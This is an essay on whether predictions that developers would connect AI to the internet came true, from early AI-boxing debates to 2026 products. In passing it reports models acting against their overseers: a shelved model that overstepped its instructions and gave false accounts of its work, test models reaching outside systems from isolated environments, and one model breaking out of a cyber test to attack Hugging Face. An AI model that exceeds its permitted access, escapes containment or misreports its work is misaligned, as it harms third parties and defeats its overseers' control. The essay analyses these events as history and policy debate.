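OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents with access to email and purchases, a day after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that overstepped its instructions. This wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because Dots used other models and OpenAI had added checks on what they could do. Still, OpenAI went ahead with the kind of product in which overstepping matters most, and delaying one model had little effect on the spread of connected agents.

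### Isolation in Codex and in training

The best-known surviving restriction on network access is in Codex. OpenAI let users turn on internet access 18 days after launching the cloud version, but has kept it off by default. The version that runs on a programmer's own computer also blocks the commands it runs from using the network unless the user allows it.

This limits the damage from prompt injection, because an agent without network access can't send a company's passwords to a stranger. But a task that needs a new software package may fail until somebody changes the setting, which would soon irritate a programmer who downloads packages several times a day.

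Programmers who need internet access can turn it on, so OpenAI loses few sales by leaving it off by default. This is probably why the default has lasted. If OpenAI had made the restriction compulsory, customers who needed the internet would have had to switch products, and the company would have faced the pressure that the early writers described. A default can prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't show how a developer behaves when isolation and sales conflict.

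OpenAI's training environments are stricter, since no customer can open them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November safety post, says that training runs have no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. In research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

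These controls followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed security incidents where models under test reached outside systems from test environments meant to be isolated. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) and other reports covered the incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the company's own incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities as signs of growing risk, and listed securing its research environments among its responses.

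If developers connect their systems because they consider them harmless, they should close channels when the evidence gets worse. The earlier record lacked evidence of this, but in 2026 OpenAI did close channels, even though this slowed its work. It did so only during development, where no customer was asking for them to be open, and it went on selling agents that could use the web. The case therefore partly supports both explanations. OpenAI isolated a model during training because it feared what the model might do, but kept it connected once it was on sale because it was useful to customers.

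According to Sotala, researchers used no confinement safeguards in 2016. Ten years later, a leading developer paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to strengthen its confinement safeguards. This contradicts the popular prediction if that prediction meant containment would steadily disappear.

### Why these restrictions lasted

A defender of the prediction can argue that the pressure in these cases was too weak to test it. OpenAI had a new model on sale, a successor on the way and more demand than it could serve. Anthropic could sell Mythos to large organisations while it prepared a version for everyone else. On this view, the companies showed only that they would accept a delay of several weeks or a restriction on a minority of customers, which hardly anyone had denied. The argument is convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, but less so for the training controls, which apply to every model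 OpenAI develops and cost it something each time.

They may also have held back because they were ahead. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that knows everyone's capability can take precautions in proportion to its lead. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. That puts GPT-6 Astra 0.3 points ahead of Fable. By that rough measure, OpenAI could hold off on an upgrade until mid-November without falling behind. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Fable's score left out nine tasks, so the 0.3-point gap means little more than that the two models were about level.

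A third explanation is that OpenAI was cautious because it wanted to avoid liability and protect its reputation. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work is a bad product, even for customers who don't worry about the long-term dangers of AI. Companies might have refused to buy GPT-6.1 Astra, or sued over what it did. Beaumont also reported that OpenAI's announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry faced pressure to be accountable for misuse. Sotala had expected established companies to hold back for fear of malfunctions, and OpenAI now had as much to lose as the companies he had in mind.

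If this third explanation is right, developers will keep restrictions that protect their customers and their own reputations, but will guard less reliably against dangers to other people. OpenAI's cyber safeguards are some evidence against this explanation, because they mainly protect strangers and inconvenience paying customers. But a major attack carried out with Astra would also be a disaster for OpenAI, so it is hard to separate the company's interests from the public's.

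A better test would be a developer that had fallen behind its competitors, had spare computing capacity, and still kept a capable model isolated while customers asked for it to be connected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in that position in 2026. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared limits suggests that it doubts how long it could keep a model isolated under those conditions.

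## Who made the predictions and who expected otherwise

In the containment debate, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would leave decisions to people, but both thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. The critics who found that danger far-fetched mostly argued about other things, such as whether a superhuman machine was possible or why it would want power. People who retell the debate often divide it into pessimists, who turned out to be right, and optimists, who were naive, but that division doesn't match what the participants wrote.

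### Positions taken before WebGPT

A prediction of web access isn't worth much if somebody made it after December 2021, when OpenAI announced WebGPT. By then, the main participants had taken these positions:

| Writer | When | Position | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Confinement is impractical, and competition favours machines without strict rules | What is possible, and what people will build |
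| Drexler, in Vinge's account | By 1993 | People can confine superhuman machines and use their results safely | What is possible |
| Karnofsky | 2011–2012 | AI will normally leave the action to a person | What people will build |
| Yudkowsky | 2012 | Most software acts without asking, because human advice costs too much | What people already build |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2013–2015 | Owners of oracles will be tempted to turn them into agents | What owners will do |
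| Gwern | 2016 | Agents will beat tools | What people will build and buy |

Drexler's claim could be true even if no company ever confined an AI system, so the record of product launches can't refute it. On the containment side, only Karnofsky made a prediction that developers' behaviour could contradict.

Drexler also saw dangers in technology. Vinge quotes his remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might decide they "no longer need citizens". Vinge is hard to classify. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise when large computer networks and their users "wake up", in which case there would be no isolated machine to confine. He also recommended linking people more closely to computers and the internet, hoping this would be safer than building a separate AI, though he admitted that some of his suggestions were a little scary.

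Yudkowsky's position before 2021 is less clear than his reputation suggests. His AI-box games were about persuasion, and his economic argument in 2012 was about approval rather than internet access. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares recall telling people who trusted in boxes that a boxed AI would be "safe, but useless", which would give developers a motive to open the box. But the prediction that owners would open it for profit is much easier to find in Sotala and Yampolskiy, or in Gwern.

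Developers who looked forward to connecting AI to outside systems made few predictions about it, probably because an engineer who wants a program to do more can just build it. The closest to a forecast was a 2012 comment by the system administrator who let programs act once they answered reliably. When OpenAI announced plugins in 2023, Willison welcomed them because they made ChatGPT "much more interesting as a general purpose tool". That was too late to count as a prediction, but many programmers probably shared his view, which doesn't concern escape from a box.

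### "Nobody would be dumb enough"

In a supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that fifteen years earlier (so around 2010), sceptics objected that "nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action". They don't name any of the sceptics.

An earlier version comes from a tweet by Yudkowsky, a then-and-now meme of a kind that doesn't usually cite sources. *The Case for Halting AI Development* (Fridman, 2023) is an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, published three weeks after OpenAI announced plugins. Tegmark retells the tweet in a clip from the interview, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*. In his retelling, people used to call Yudkowsky stupid for worrying, because developers would obviously "never connect it to the internet" and would study it in a box, but now they were saying "LOL let's make a chatbot".

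Yudkowsky told the story again to the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025. Big Think quotes him as saying that "people would always say" a superintelligence would go into a box without an internet connection, but that in real life everybody connects AI to the internet immediately. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) also reports his commercial explanation, that companies were spending $500 billion on data centres to sell employers subscriptions at $2,000 a month, not to sell $20 subscriptions.

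The foolish act varies between these versions. In the supplement it is giving an AI freedom of action, and in the tweet and the Klein interview it is connecting an AI to the internet. When Soares told the story in 2026, he added training AIs to run autonomously. The kind of AI varies too. Yudkowsky told Klein that people were talking about superintelligence, while Tegmark's retelling refers to "really strong AI". A sceptic from 2010 could fairly have replied in 2023 that ChatGPT was neither. That reply was much weaker by 2026, when OpenAI was selling web-connected agents built on a model that met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

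Sam Harris described the same assumption in the 2018 podcast, more than three years before WebGPT, which is one good reason to think Yudkowsky and Soares didn't invent the sceptics. But Harris didn't name anyone either, and he seems to have meant people in general rather than experts.

### What the critics wrote

No prominent critic of AI risk appears to have published the claim in similar words before 2021. The psychologist Steven Pinker came closest in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argued that scenarios in which an AI destroys the world by following its instructions too literally are self-refuting, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so idiotic" that they put it in charge of everything before checking how it works.

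This resembles the claim in tone more than in content. Pinker was ruling out giving an untested AI total control, which is very different from letting a tested AI read web pages. Developers did test their systems before connecting them, and published some of what went wrong. Elsewhere in the essay, Pinker writes that an AI trying to seize power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated by giving it factories, infrastructure and robots. He evidently didn't expect them to, but he wasn't predicting that anyone would isolate the AI as a precaution.

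Pinker's remarks a year earlier make it even less likely that he assumed AI would be isolated. Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying that if Elon Musk took the AI threat seriously, he would stop building self-driving cars, "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see". A self-driving car acts in the physical world without a person approving each action, and Pinker expected AI to do that and thought it would be fine.

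Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave advice rather than a forecast. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and disagreed with much of it. He thought that programs controlling the power grid or nuclear weapons should be conventional ones whose behaviour people understand very well. He also thought an off switch was "very easily done", since builders could hide a device inside a robot that would cut its power on a signal or set off a small grenade.

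Davis's suggestion of putting a grenade inside a robot presumably means he didn't expect the robot to be confined. He also proposed teaching an AI ethics by telling it to avoid anything that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, and he assumed it would have read their biographies on the web. Although Davis was a critic of Bostrom, he was closer to favouring a ban than to claiming that nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous AI. He conceded that "some foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligence with no moral sense", and he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

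Other critics also pointed to the off switch. An article in Skeptic notes in brackets that Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-making machine, which uses up the universe, is "apparently without an off switch". But a machine with an off switch can still be connected to the internet.

The best match for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about "skeptics" may be a remark by Karnofsky, who wasn't a sceptic about AI risk. In 2011 he told Tallinn that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook Google Maps up to a car. The remark dates from the right period and was wrong in the way the claim describes, although it was about letting software act rather than about the internet. If Yudkowsky and Soares had people like Karnofsky in mind, "skeptics" is a misleading word for them.

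MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objected that Davis had credited Bostrom with stronger claims than Bostrom made. The story about foolish sceptics may likewise overstate what Davis and Pinker claimed. Many people probably did say something similar in conversation, at talks or in forum comments, where nobody kept a record. The story is fair evidence that the assumption was common, but poor evidence that informed critics publicly argued for it and were proved wrong.

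### Reactions in 2021 and 2023

When OpenAI announced WebGPT, a reader of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, asked whether this meant OpenAI had let its AI out of the box. One reply was that OpenAI had no AGI to let out. Commenters then discussed whether GPT-3 was general and whether an AGI would have to be able to drive a car. Even people who had followed the debate for years had no agreed test for whether containment had failed.

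Another reader concluded that the kind of organisation that would develop AGI doesn't use boxing. Someone replied with a version of the old joke about communism: "True AI boxing, comrade, has just never been tried!" The joke mocked people who still believed in boxing, but it was also roughly true. If companies don't try to contain their systems, their record can show only that they didn't want to pay for containment, and not whether it works.

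The plugins announcement in March 2023 drew more mockery, most of it because OpenAI had imposed careful restrictions but connected its model to outside services anyway. The safety researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad (2023), pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code sandbox off from the internet for safety while its partner Zapier let the same model carry out over 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps. A forum user, throwaway2367, imagined Yudkowsky reading the safety section and summarised it as "We are very secure: only GET requests are allowed".

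A sceptic who disagreed with Dalrymple replied that the model had no goals. Giving it real-world controls could be dangerous in the way that a self-driving car is dangerous, the sceptic said, but a model of this type would never take over the world. When connection actually happened, then, this sceptic saw it as not very important, rather than as foolish or surprising.

In his post on the launch, *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the plugins "super cool and super useful" but was scathing about their safety. Of the browser's restriction to GET requests, he wrote, "I wonder how long that restriction will last." It lasted 22 months, until the release of Operator. He also doubted that plugins changed much in principle, since any programmer could already connect GPT-4 to other software through the API. But he thought they made this easier for users and developers, and might encourage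 bad habits. He added that OpenAI had trained the model to know when to call on a plugin, which outsiders couldn't do themselves.

One commenter under the post had felt more optimistic after reading about OpenAI's safety research a week earlier, and called plugins "the exact opposite of what I expected". This worried reader had presumably come across the argument that developers would connect their systems, but didn't expect OpenAI to do it that month.

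### Whether the pessimists helped it happen

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that the prediction had helped make itself come true. By this account, Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, and technology optimists proposed putting it in a box. Yudkowsky persuaded them that a box wouldn't work, so by the 2020s they didn't bother with one. The commenter agreed with him about the box but wondered whether a strong campaign for boxing would have delayed Bing Chat and the plugins by a year or two, or even indefinitely. The commenter found it strange to complain that something hadn't happened when nobody had said "this needs to happen".

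Sotala and Yampolskiy had recommended confinement, and Tegmark told Fridman that safety researchers had warned for years against connecting AI to the internet. But one reader's account gives some support to the idea that the mood about containment was discouraging. A year earlier, the reader had proposed training an AI on data that didn't mention people or computers, keeping it in a sandbox and selling the games and art it made. The objection at the time was that this wouldn't hold a superhuman machine and would at best gain a little time. A few months later, the reader said, the idea had begun to look reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

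In a separate discussion, someone defended partial measures with a chess analogy. The program Stockfish would beat this person a hundred times in a row without its queen, but usually lost when it also played without its rooks. Similarly, the person argued, a box that couldn't hold a superintelligence might still slow down a weaker AI.

Discouragement would have mattered only if developers were listening, and there is evidence that WebGPT's developers were. An OpenAI researcher who had worked on it addressed the worry that this kind of research might lead to AI being "let out of the box", and thought the case for that worry was weak. The researcher argued that a more capable AI needs less access to do harm, so only heavy restrictions would add much safety, and they would place burdens on research "that are hard to justify". The first half of that argument is very close to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky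 concluded that nobody should rely on a box, but a developer could instead conclude that a box wasn't worth building.

While the WebGPT team was still wondering whether the risks were significant, a second researcher advised that they clearly weren't. This researcher believed the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if there had been more convincing arguments that the risks were significant. If that's right, a handful of people worried about AI risk, at least one of whom advised in favour of the project, could have stopped OpenAI's first web browser.

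However, WebGPT was a research prototype with no paying customers. The same influence would have had to work on Microsoft, which reportedly ignored OpenAI's own warnings about Bing Chat, and on Facebook, whose chatbot was searching the internet before WebGPT. It would also have had to work on OpenAI after ChatGPT's users started asking for plugins. Toran Bruce Richards didn't need anyone's approval to publish Auto-GPT. One person in the 2023 discussion who favoured boxing thought the companies would probably have resisted it because they wanted as much capability as they could get.

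The self-fulfilling explanation is plausible for WebGPT but weak for most of what came later. A campaign for boxing might have slowed OpenAI and perhaps made read-only browsing last longer, but it is hard to see how it would have kept the whole industry offline. OpenAI said it isolated its training runs in 2026 because of an incident in its own test environment and the possible cyber capabilities of its next model.

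### Why it is hard to score the forecasters

People repeat the forecasts that came true and mostly forget the rest. Vinge's essay records one that failed, the statistician I. J. Good's claim in the 1960s that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that neural networks, which language models are built on, had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, although he added that he drew no particular conclusion from this. Neither this remark nor what he said about boxes is a fair measure of his foresight on its own.

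Chance alone can produce an impressive record if there are enough forecasters. If 20 writers each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. The writers in this debate had reasons for their predictions, so the example shows only why picking out the most successful writer afterwards proves little.

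Tegmark's list of warnings has a similar problem. He told Fridman that safety researchers had warned against teaching AI to write code or connecting it to the internet, and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned against teaching it about human psychology. Developers had done all three, but Tegmark compiled the list afterwards and had less reason to include warnings they had heeded.

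Vague forecasts are also hard to get wrong. Vinge gave actual dates for superhuman intelligence to avoid this problem, after a fellow writer, Charles Platt, pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years' time for thirty years. Almost nobody dated their predictions about containment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding to *If Anyone Builds It*, complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united people worried about AI safety. When a loose community has written thousands of essays, at least one will usually fit whatever has just happened.

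The people who judge which predictions were right are rarely neutral. Yudkowsky and Soares are the main source for the story about the foolish sceptics, which makes their own side look good. Much of the discussion of who was right took place on the website that Yudkowsky founded. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have a stake as well. Barnett and his colleagues open their reply by noting that people say the work Barnett's group does will destroy the world.

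In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz, who belongs to the same community as Yudkowsky, discussed this in August on *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He called it both a "total LessWrong victory" and a "total LessWrong defeat", because everything was going the way people on LessWrong had predicted.

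He then said that they had imagined an AI hacking its way out of a box, but hadn't considered that somebody might forget to block its internet access, so that the model could get online just by opening a browser window. "I did not see that one coming," he added. As far as his account goes, OpenAI didn't leave that connection open to please a customer or beat a rival. The incident therefore gives more support to the general view that containment fails than to the prediction that commercial pressure would be the cause.
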